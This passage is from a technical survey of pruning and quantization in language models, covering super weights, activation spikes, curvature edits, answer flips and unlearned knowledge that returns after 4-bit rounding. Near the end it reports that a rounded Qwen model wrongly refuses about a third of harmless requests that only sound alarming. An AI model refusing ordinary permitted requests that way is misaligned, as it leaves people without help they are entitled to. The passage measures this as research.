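Early work on small networks suggested that most weights were dispensable, because magnitude pruning (deleting the smallest weights), usually combined with retraining, produced extremely sparse networks that still performed well. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed an explanation, the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. The sparse network often did as well as the full one, so they suggested that a large random network contains a small "winning ticket" that could have learned the task alone. The hypothesis is about what a sparse network can learn, and does not imply that the deleted weights were doing nothing in the trained network.

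Magnitude pruning worked much less well on large language models. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, without retraining it. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. The 65-billion-weight version lost only 0.3 points with Wanda. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarizes another 2023 study, which found that 30–50% of the weights in large pretrained models could be removed without retraining. Within that range, magnitude pruning did as well as lottery-ticket methods, which need much more computation.

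More recent results agree that light pruning is cheap. In *SwiftPrune* (2025), removing 30% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B with Wanda lowered average accuracy from 64.1% to 63.7%. Higher levels of pruning are usually reported as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, pruned the same model much further:

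| Weights removed | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, SparseGPT | Perplexity, gradual pruning with training | Accuracy, gradual pruning with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 60.2% |
| 70% | 77 | 28 | 11.0 | 49.2% |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119 | 14.2 | 44.5% |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 21.0 | 38.8% |

Wanda and SparseGPT delete all the chosen weights at once, without retraining. The gradual method deletes them in 32 stages and trains a small set of the remaining weights between stages, so the model partly recovers before the next deletion. It scores each weight by its size times the average size of its gradient.

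Training after pruning helps too. After Wanda had removed 90% of the weights, retraining all the surviving ones brought the perplexity down from 6,477 to 31. But the result depends on which weights pruning removed. One retraining method reached a perplexity of 39 when it started from Wanda's selection and 31 when it started from SparseGPT's.

The perplexities make the recovery look better than it is. After Wanda alone, the 90%-pruned model predicted text so poorly that its 32.6% score on the accuracy tests is close to what it would get by guessing. The gradual method scored 38.8%, about 6 points higher, while the intact model scored 28 points higher. By this measure, the gradually pruned model kept less than a quarter of the original's ability.

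In newer models, the damage from pruning also depends on the model's size. *S³* (2026) tested pruning that sets two of every four neighboring weights to zero, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can run faster. Without retraining, the best method raised perplexity from 16.4 to 27.9 on the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-4B, and from 26 to 126 on the 0.6-billion-weight version. Another method preserved each layer's outputs more accurately on the smaller model, but its perplexity was worse, at 154. Preserving each layer's outputs separately, as accurately as possible, therefore does not guarantee the best final predictions.

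Structured pruning removes whole units, which makes a model faster on ordinary hardware but gives engineers less choice about what to delete. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports these average accuracies:

| Model | Intact | 20% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1% | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% |

Such tests mostly ask a model to choose among given answers. Writing an answer is harder for a pruned model, because an early mistake affects everything that follows. In *POP* (2026), one existing method of structured pruning cut a Llama 3 model's average score on five generation tasks from 44.6% to 19.7% when it removed 20% of the structure, and to 1.5% when it removed 40%. The percentage of weights that a language model can do without therefore depends on the model's size, the pruning method, any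 retraining and the kind of test.

### Super weights and activation spikes

Averages over many weights also hide differences in how much each weight matters. Chen and colleagues ranked the weights in image classifiers by size, deleted different bands of the ranking, and retrained the remaining weights. Their larger networks recovered after most of these deletions, but not after the deletion of a narrow band around the top 0.1%. In some language models, importance is far more concentrated.

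Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting one particular weight, which they called a super weight, stops LLaMA-7B from writing coherent text:

| LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One super weight deleted | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight deleted, activation spike restored | 50.1% | 721 |

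Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, but its position sets it apart. Each layer of the model has a feed-forward block, which expands a token's activations into a longer list and then compresses them with a matrix called the down-projection. In the third layer, entry 7,003 of the longer list becomes unusually large. The super weight multiplies this entry and adds the product to channel 3,968 of the output, creating a huge spike. Skip connections, which add each layer's output to a running total, then carry the spike through the rest of the network at a constant size.

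Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described such spikes in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A few activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others, and their values stay nearly the same whatever the input. In LLaMA-2-7B they occur in channels 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in this model feeds channel 2,533. The spikes act as constants that the network adds to its calculations, and they make attention heads concentrate on the tokens where they occur, which are called attention sinks.

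*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single channel determines which tokens develop a spike. When that channel's value at the input to a certain feed-forward block is extreme enough, the block's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of the down-projection matrix, and those columns already have the shape of the spike.

The spike accounts for only part of the super weight's effect. Yu and colleagues deleted the weight and restored the spike, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy but left the perplexity above 700. In their test prompt, "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. On average, deleting the weight made "the" about twice as likely and a comma ten times as likely.

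The spikes matter more in some models than in others. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero raised perplexity above 10^24 in one model but left it between 7 and 13 in another.

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the spikes in such models to a few experts. Deleting 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 89.6% to 42.4%, while deleting random experts had almost no effect. In the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, deleting 10 of 15,677 experts cut the average score on five difficult tests from 75.6% to 1.8%.

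In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for individual super weights in four mixture-of-experts models. All four had spikes and candidate weights, but deleting the candidates stopped only the Qwen3 model from writing coherently. The Qwen3 candidates were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had found. Some candidates in the study came from a single prompt, and their spikes disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts.

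Subramanian and colleagues tested whether the spikes depend on the input by running 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.3 billion weights. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 samples, while the next most consistent position did so in only 63%. The nine are spread over layers 1 to 12, but the two super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for this model are both in layer 1. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that deleting any of the nine would severely damage the model. Deleting both listed super weights did severe damage, raising perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951.

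The researchers also deleted the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. This had no measurable effect, even though Qwen2.5's largest weights were bigger than OLMo-1B's, which is good evidence that size alone does not identify a super weight. The researchers conclude that super weights are not universal, but the evidence that these five models have none is weak because they did not search the models for weights that produce spikes.

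These experiments also show that a single test can mislead. Deleting two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity about 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could still often rank the right answer above three wrong ones. By contrast, removing DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts raised its perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2, but the model could no longer solve the reasoning problems.

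### Training only the important weights

If a few weights matter so much, training only those might seem an efficient way to teach a model a new task. Subramanian and colleagues found that it isn't. They compared several ways of training OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, where guessing scores about 25%:

| What they trained | Number of trained values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| The top 100 "super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
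| The top 4,096 "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| The top 4,096 and their neighbors in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| 4,096 random positions in the same layers | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| A low-rank update to the same layers | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

Training a few thousand weights at random positions worked, so sparsity was not the cause of the failure, though this result comes from a single run. The researchers argue that super weights need coordinated changes in the weights around them, which a low-rank update (a change spread across a whole matrix) can provide.

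A simpler explanation may be that the learning rate, which was the same in every experiment, was too high for such sensitive weights. Training only the selected weights changed them by 8.2% on average, and some by 30%. Calling them super weights is also misleading. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, so nearly all of the 4,096 were merely large weights.

### Removing weight components by curvature

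In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed combinations of weights, rather than individual ones, from a language model and measured which abilities got worse.

The researchers estimated the Hessian with K-FAC, an approximation that needs only two smaller matrices for each weight matrix. One records which activations going into the weights tend to occur together, and the other does the same for the gradients coming out. Pairing an eigenvector of the first with an eigenvector of the second gives a component of the weight matrix, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the component's curvature. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, the researchers expressed the weights as a sum of these components, kept the ones with the highest curvature until they accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the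 rest.

The method relies on averaging curvature over many texts. Suppose one component helps with every text and has a curvature of 1 on each, while another only helps recite one memorized passage and has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on 999 other texts. The average is 1 for the shared component and 0.1 for the memorization component, so removing the flattest components first deletes the memorized passage before it affects the shared component. A component that supports one rare behavior, such as a backdoor, can therefore have nearly the same average curvature as one that does nothing.

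Recitation almost disappeared. Before the edit, the model continued 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, for 48 tokens. Afterwards it did so for 3.4%. On historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose their settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities fell by very different amounts:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
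|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

On one arithmetic problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of a difficult exam fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, but its computer science score stayed at about 26%. The model mostly retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives, one of the least common kinds of fact in the test, fell by 78%.

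These differences are better evidence of what the deleted components do than a general decline would be, because the tests on which the model still did well serve as controls. The reason for the differences is less certain. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialized directions that few other texts use, but they can't tell whether those directions store memorized sums or carry out precise calculations. They also expect that further training could make the model produce some of the suppressed text again.

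The evidence for ordering components by curvature specifically is weaker. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest singular components of certain matrices without measuring curvature, reduced recitation to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. Ordering by curvature had a clearer advantage in a model with 1 billion weights, where it reduced recitation of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

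An experiment with image classifiers provides a clearer test, because the researchers knew which examples the network had memorized. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. After the curvature edit, the network gave 3.5% of these images their false label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. The deleted components had also been hurting performance on new images, where accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

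### Inputs on which pruned models disagree

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues studied which inputs image classifiers handle worse after some of their weights are removed. They compared the predictions of pruned and unpruned networks on each image, and called the images where the predictions differed "pruning identified exemplars", or PIEs. These images were also harder for people to classify. Many had wrong labels, were of poor quality or showed several objects.

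Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for text in *As easy as PIE*. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, and an older type of network called a BiLSTM, with four datasets and eight pruning methods. For each setting they trained 30 copies and took the majority answer, which reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs. This table gives the share of test examples on which pruned and unpruned BERT disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another:

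| Weights removed | Gradual pruning by gradient and size, with retraining | Random deletion before training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 26% |
| 70% | 8% | 32% |
| 90% | 13% | 66% |
| 99% | 28% | 66% |

In one example, the first sentence described a woman painting a mural of a woman's face, and the second said that there was a woman painting. The unpruned model correctly answered that the second follows from the first, but the pruned model answered that the two contradict each other.

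The affected texts were longer on average and had more difficult words. The unpruned models also did worse on them than on the other texts, and pruning reduced accuracy on them much more than it did overall. That larger drop partly follows from how the affected texts were defined, since accuracy can change only where answers change. The more informative finding is that the changes fall mostly on hard inputs, so a test made up of easy questions will underestimate the damage.

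Tropeano and colleagues also report that most of the examples with the greatest influence on training are among those affected. For BERT, affected examples made up as much as 80–100% of the most influential group. But the influence score measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct label during training, so a high score may largely be another sign that an example is hard.

### What deletion can show

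A weight can be active in the intact model and still survive deletion without a visible loss. The first row of the small matrix, with weights 0.5 and 2, shows how:

| Weights | Output for inputs 10 and 1 | Output for inputs 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 2 (original) | 7 | 20.5 |
| 0.5 and 0 (one weight deleted) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0 (deleted, survivor adjusted) | 7 | 0.7 |

If the only test input is 10 and 1, the adjusted version still outputs exactly 7, because the remaining weight now makes up the 2 that the deleted weight supplied. It doesn't make up for the deleted weight on the untested input, where that weight supplied 20 of the original 20.5.

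Retraining a pruned model makes it much more likely that the remaining weights will take over the function of the removed ones. If a model recovers after losing 90% of its weights, the experiment shows that the remaining 10% can be trained to produce much of the original behavior, but the intact model may have produced it differently. To get evidence about the intact model, experimenters have to leave the remaining weights unchanged. Even then, deleting weights one at a time can miss those that compensate for each other, and there are far too many possible groups of weights to test them all.

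Damage after a deletion is easier to interpret. It shows that the model depended on the deleted weight, but not that the weight is specific to any one ability. To show that, researchers need to find that the deletion harms one ability while leaving others intact, and compare it with deletions of similar size elsewhere in the network.

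## Rounding weights: what quantization preserves and what it changes

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a limited set of values. This changes nearly every weight slightly, whereas pruning can leave the surviving weights unchanged.

### Rounding to a grid

Four bits can distinguish 16 levels. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces the levels evenly and sets the distance between them, called the step, from the largest weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual formula:

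step = largest |weight| / 2^(bits − 1)

Each weight then becomes the nearest multiple of the step. If the weight largest in magnitude is −0.8, the 4-bit step is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and the levels run from −0.8 to 0.7.

| Original weight | 4 bits, step 0.1 | 8 bits, step 0.00625 | 4 bits with an outlier of −8, step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.33125 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.11875 | 0 |
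| −0.04 | 0 | −0.0375 | 0 |

With a step of 0.1, rounding moves almost every weight by 0.05 or less. The last column shows the same four weights in a matrix that also contains a weight of −8. This single outlier increases the step to 1, so three of the four weights round to zero, which has the same effect as pruning them.

To limit this damage, engineers divide each matrix into small blocks and give each block its own scale. An outlier then coarsens the grid only within its own block. The scales also take up space. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, 16 weights share one 8-bit scale, so storage averages (4 × 16 + 8)/16 = 4.5 bits per weight, as Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* calculates. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 4. MXFP4, another common format, uses blocks of 32. Both formats space their levels unevenly, at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2,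 3, 4 and 6 times the scale, with finer steps near zero, where most weights lie.

Activations are often harder to round than weights because some language models produce activation spikes. If an 8-bit grid has to reach a spike 1,000 times larger than a typical activation, its step is about eight times the typical activation, so typical activations round to zero. Many schemes therefore round only the weights, or keep activations at 8 bits when the weights have 4.

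More careful methods use sample text, called calibration data, to choose how to round. GPTQ, a relative of Optimal Brain Surgeon, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for earlier rounding errors. Suppose two weights are both 0.14 and each multiplies an input of 1, so their combined output is 0.28. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0.1, which gives 0.2. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.1, adds the lost 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.18 to 0.2, which gives 0.3. AWQ, another popular method, enlarges the weights that multiply the largest activations before rounding and shrinks those activations to match. This scaling alone doesn't change the function, but it makes the rounding error smaller relative to those weights.

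Engineers also leave sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, so a file's label can understate its average number of bits per weight. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used a "4-bit" copy of Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Only the experts that the model selects for each token had 4-bit weights, while the attention matrices and the output layer kept 16-bit weights. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files directly and found that a "2-bit" copy of Qwen3.6-27B mixed nine storage types and averaged 2.8 bits per weight, and a "4-bit" copy averaged 5.2.

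### Training with rounding

All these methods round a model's weights after training, which is called post-training quantization. In quantization-aware training, the network runs on rounded weights while it is still learning, so training can compensate for the rounding errors.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes how to train a network with rounded weights. The optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of each expert weight. At every training step, the software rounds the master copy to 4 bits, runs the network on the rounded values, computes the gradients for those values and uses them to update the master copy. Using those gradients for the master copy is a deliberate approximation called the straight-through estimator. The true derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so using it would stop the weights from being trained.

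The master copy lets small updates add up. With a step of 0.1, the network uses 0.1 for a master weight of 0.14. After three updates of 0.005, the master weight reaches 0.155 and the network uses 0.2. Without the master copy, rounding would erase each of these updates.

### What precision current open models come in

Several leading open-weight models of 2026 have 4-bit weights from the start. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion weights in MXFP4 with 8-bit activations, the result of quantization-aware training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights and, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), stores its experts in 4 bits and most of the rest in 8. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) also lists MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and OpenAI's older GPT-OSS-20B among models released with quantized weights.

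Thinking Machines Lab went further with Inkling 2 Small, whose expert layers use 4-bit values in every forward pass, from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. The backward passes, which compute the gradients, use 8 bits because rounding errors that are consistently in one direction can build up there. The company knows of no larger model trained this way.

These models have no 16-bit original to compare with. When a user on Hugging Face asked Moonshot AI for a 16-bit Kimi K3, others replied that the 4-bit version is the model. DeepSeek's 32-bit master weights are not an original either, because the network did not run on them during that stage of training. Anyone can expand 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file, but the weights keep their coarsely rounded values.

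Post-training quantization is still common. When Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen4-35B-A3B in December 2026, it added a separate 8-bit copy, listed in Qwen's *Collections*. The software company Unsloth offers versions from 1 to 8 bits, which need between 10 and 40 gigabytes of memory, according to its *Qwen4 35B-A3B* guide. People who say they use "Qwen4" may therefore be running quite different weights.

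### Flips

Dutta and colleagues, who coined the term "flips", used six quantization schemes and compared the quantized models with their 16-bit originals on seven tests, mostly using the Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the originals, but flips often affected 5% or more of the answers and reached 13.6%. Only one scheme caused almost no flips. It used GPTQ to round the weights to 8 bits without rounding the activations.

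Quantization corrects about as many answers as it spoils, even though a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one. This is because models' wrong answers have a smaller lead in probability over the runner-up, so rounding changes them more often. On MMLU, a four-option exam, the largest Llama 2 model's top option led by 0.76 when it was right, but only 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

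At those rates, if the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, rounding changes 30 of its right answers and about 53 of its wrong ones. If between a third and a half of the changed wrong answers become correct, the model gains 18 to 26 correct answers and loses 30. Its score falls by about one percentage point or less, although around 50 answers have switched between right and wrong. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the figures by 20–40%.

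Perplexity has the same weakness. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and its rounded copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.16 both times, so the perplexity is equal. KL divergence would reflect the change. On MMLU, the rankings of compressed models by KL divergence and by flips had a correlation of 0.98.

Harder tasks had more flips. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, 2–4% of answers flipped, compared with 12–30% on GSM8K's math problems. As with pruned models, an early change can affect the rest of a written solution. If rounding has a 0.1% chance of changing each token, a 200-token solution has an 18% chance of changing somewhere. Larger models had fewer flips, but 3–8% of answers still flipped in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 at 4 bits.

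Models that write long chains of reasoning are more vulnerable to this compounding. InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking because long outputs typically get worse after ordinary quantization. The 4-bit version generated text about twice as fast.

Average scores hold up well on other current models. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen3.6-27B kept its scores on GSM8K and a corrected version of MMLU down to 2.8 bits per weight. A one-bit version scored 87.7% on the corrected MMLU, against 95.2% at full precision, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 4.8% to 12.3%. *VR-SparseQuant* converted models that already had quantized weights to another 4-bit format and tested them on four tasks, including the use of software tools. The converted MiniMax model did better than the released one on three tasks, and the most thoroughly converted DeepSeek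 model did better on two. Because rounding can raise a score as well as lower it, these averages are a poor measure of how many individual answers changed.

### How much noise a network tolerates

Rounding errors behave roughly like random noise, so researchers can study their effect by measuring how much noise a network tolerates. In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, Tarawneh (2026) adds random noise to every weight matrix and its input activations, scaled to the typical size of the values in each. The noise floor is the level at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance. For a ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy, this is the noise level at which accuracy reaches 50%. For language models, Tarawneh uses the level at which the accuracy of the top next-token prediction halves.

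A step of 0.1 produces a typical rounding error of 0.1/√12, or about 0.03. If the weights in the block have a typical size of 0.3, that is 10% noise. Tarawneh's floor for the smallest GPT-2 is 14.6%, so 4-bit rounding can come fairly close to it. However, rounding only the weights does less harm than adding noise to both weights and activations.

One might expect deeper networks to be more fragile, since every layer adds errors and later layers can magnify them. In GPT-2 the reverse happened:

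| GPT-2 layers | Noise floor | Amplification | Floor × amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.146 | 7.26 | 1.06 |
| 24 | 0.205 | 5.49 | 1.13 |
| 36 | 0.261 | 3.85 | 1.01 |
| 48 | 0.301 | 3.39 | 1.02 |

Amplification measures how fast the predictions change when the noise is still tiny. It is the square root of twice the mean KL divergence, divided by the noise level. Because the product in the last column is almost constant, an engineer could estimate the floor of a GPT-2 model from a quick measurement at full precision. The deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so these figures don't show that depth made them more robust.

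Tarawneh's experiments on small networks separate the two by keeping the width fixed. In plain networks without skip connections, tolerance fell steeply with depth, and each doubling of the number of layers required about 1.2 more bits. In networks with skip connections, the result depended on the scale applied to each layer's output before it was added to the running total. With a fixed scale, the noise floor fell from 0.38 at 8 layers to 0.20 at 64. When the scale shrank with the square root of the depth, the floor stayed at about 0.4. A small image transformer with this shrinking scale needed 3.0 bits with 2 layers and 2.3 bits with 32. These results compare architectures, whereas the learning coefficient tracked compressibility within a single model's training.

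Training with noise roughly doubled the tolerance of shallow networks, but the benefit shrank with depth and disappeared in plain networks of 24 layers. Too little training may explain part of this decline, which became about half as steep when Tarawneh doubled the training time of one image network. The study did not test training with noise on large language models, so it gives little reason to doubt that quantization-aware training works for a model like Kimi K3.

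Tarawneh also tested whether the floor depends on how confident a network is. Changing the labels during training altered the top answer's typical lead by up to a factor of five, but moved the floor by no more than 16%. This seems to conflict with Dutta and colleagues' finding that answers with a small lead flip most. The two findings may apply to different amounts of noise. Slight noise mainly flips answers with a small lead, while noise at the floor is strong enough to disrupt confident answers too. A network with noise far below its floor can therefore still have many flips.

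### A memory that survives rounding but not pruning

A network that tolerates rounding may not tolerate pruning. Tamamori (2026), in *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions*, studied an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and restores them from a starting state. The network had 100 on-off units and stored 300 random patterns. Rounding its weights to 2 bits left recall perfect, and accuracy stayed high even at 1 bit, but deleting the smallest 10% of the weights caused a significant drop in accuracy.

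The reason appears to be that training pushed the weights into two clusters, one positive and one negative. If the weights lie between −1.2 and 1.2, a 2-bit grid has levels at −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. Rounding then moves no weight by more than 0.4 and never changes a sign. Deleting a weight of 0.7 removes its whole contribution, and in such a network even the smallest weights contribute something. In most language models, the weights cluster around zero instead, so magnitude pruning removes tiny weights first.

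The quadratic formula for small weight changes predicts that the loss of stability under rounding grows with the square of the step, and the observed loss grew a little more slowly. The recall test was easy, because the network started from the stored pattern itself and only had to keep it for one update. The experiment is also far too small to predict how a language model will behave. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a network has one general amount of redundancy that any compression method could use up.

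### What rounding does to a small update

Developers often change a finished model slightly, for instance to correct an answer or suppress a topic. Rounding the weights to a fixed set of values afterwards can erase that change.

Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and training raises every weight by 0.01. Take ten weights at 0.305, 0.315 and so on up to 0.395. The boundary between rounding to 0.3 and rounding to 0.4 is at 0.35, and only the weight at 0.345 crosses it. After rounding, nine of the ten weights are the same as before training and the tenth is higher by 0.1.

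The total change is still the same. The ten weights rose by a total of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 before rounding, and one of them rose by 0.1 after rounding. With 1,000 such weights, each multiplying an input of 1, the update raises the output by 10. In the rounded network, about 100 weights rise by 0.1 each, which also raises the output by 10, plus or minus about 1. Rounding therefore preserves the total of a small, even update on average, but concentrates the change in the weights that were close to a rounding boundary.

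A smaller update moves fewer weights to a different quantization level. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, changes each weight of Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.000001. The distance between 4-bit levels is about 0.00084, so roughly one weight in 840 would change level. In an output that sums 4,096 weighted inputs, about five weights would then account for the whole update. The average change is still correct, but the random variation around it is nearly half as large as the update.

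### Unlearning undone by rounding

Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding can bring back knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. They started from "target" models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then applied six unlearning methods. These were gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which both make the unwanted text less likely, each used alone or with one of two constraints that protect other abilities. One constraint continues training on text the model should keep, and the other penalizes KL divergence from the target model on that text.

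For comparison, the researchers trained a model that never saw the material to be forgotten. They then rounded all the models. This table shows how closely each model's continuation of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
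| Gradient ascent, KL constraint | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference optimization, KL constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Preference optimization, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model serves as a control. Its score did not rise at 4 bits, so rounding does not create knowledge of the novels. Gradient ascent alone appears to resist rounding only because it ruined the model, which also scored zero on material it should have kept. GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as round-to-nearest on the news articles.

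For the constrained methods, Zhang and colleagues report that models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before rounding and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The second figure appears to be relative to the rounded target, which had also lost some knowledge. Measured against the unrounded target, the average of their two memorization scores at 4 bits is about 62%. Some of that is not memory of the training text, since the rounded retrained model still scored 36 on questions about the news articles, compared with 54 for the rounded target and 50–54 for the rounded unlearned models. The effect remains large after both corrections.

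Zhang and colleagues explain why rounding can bring back unlearned knowledge. Unlearning methods use very low learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so most weights change too little to round to a different 4-bit level. *QUAIL* (2026) confirms that few weights change level, finding that more than 99.9% stay on the same one at 4 bits. Rounding also undid some of the harm that unlearning had caused. After unlearning by gradient ascent with continued training, a model scored 34.2 on news questions it was supposed to keep answering. Rounding it to 4 bits raised the score to 47.7, almost the same as that of the original model rounded to 4 bits.

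But vanishing updates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The ten weights above show that a change of less than half a step usually, but not always, leaves a weight on the same level, whereas *QUAIL* states this without exceptions. The weights that do change level preserve the update on average. The 8-bit results are also hard to explain this way. An 8-bit grid is 16 times finer, so if fewer than 0.1% of weights change level at 4 bits, fewer than about 2% should do so at 8 bits. More than 98% of the weights would then still match those of the rounded target, yet the 8-bit models did not recover the knowledge. This argument combines figures from different studies, so counting the changed weights in the original models at both precisions would be a better test.

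*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers an explanation that fits the 8-bit results better. It argues that unlearning reaches a sharp minimum, where the model suppresses the knowledge only while its weights stay within a very small region. On this account, rounding moves the weights out of that region and undoes the suppression, while the original knowledge survives. Based on the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, the typical rounding error is about 240 times as large as the unlearning update at 4 bits and about 15 times as large at 8 bits.

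Later studies agree that the effect exists but differ on its size. On the news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* finds that the average share of knowledge retained rises from 13% to 54% at 4 bits. *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that the knowledge returned with every gradient-based method, but with recovery gaps of only 0.06 to 0.07.

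All the proposed remedies make the change larger or more robust. Zhang and colleagues raise the learning rate but train only the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted text. With gradient ascent and the KL constraint, their method cut the 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. With continued training instead of the KL constraint, it also cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. *Forgetting That Sticks* edits a small set of weights and requires each edit to exceed a minimum size, while *QUAIL* trains for a minimum change in the logits.

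### Safety tests on rounded models

The unlearning results show that a safety evaluation of the original model does not always apply to the rounded one. An inspector who tested only the 16-bit model would have concluded that the text of the novels had been removed. However, unlearning may be unusually fragile, and most safety training is much more extensive.

Ferrara tested whether other safety properties survive rounding, using versions of Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits to about one bit per weight and three versions of Gemma-4-31B. The Qwen model's results on the standard tests hardly changed. At every level of rounding, it refused 98% of harmful requests and wrongly refused about a third of harmless requests that sound alarming. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, it chose the unbiased answer about 97% of the time. When two versions both score 97%, their answers can differ on at most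 6% of the questions.

Answers to open questions looked much worse. Ferrara used questions in eight languages that leave room for a stereotype without asking for one. A landlord, for example, asks how to deal with late-paying tenants, some of whom are students and some middle-aged. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an independent judge, found stereotypes in about a quarter of the answers:

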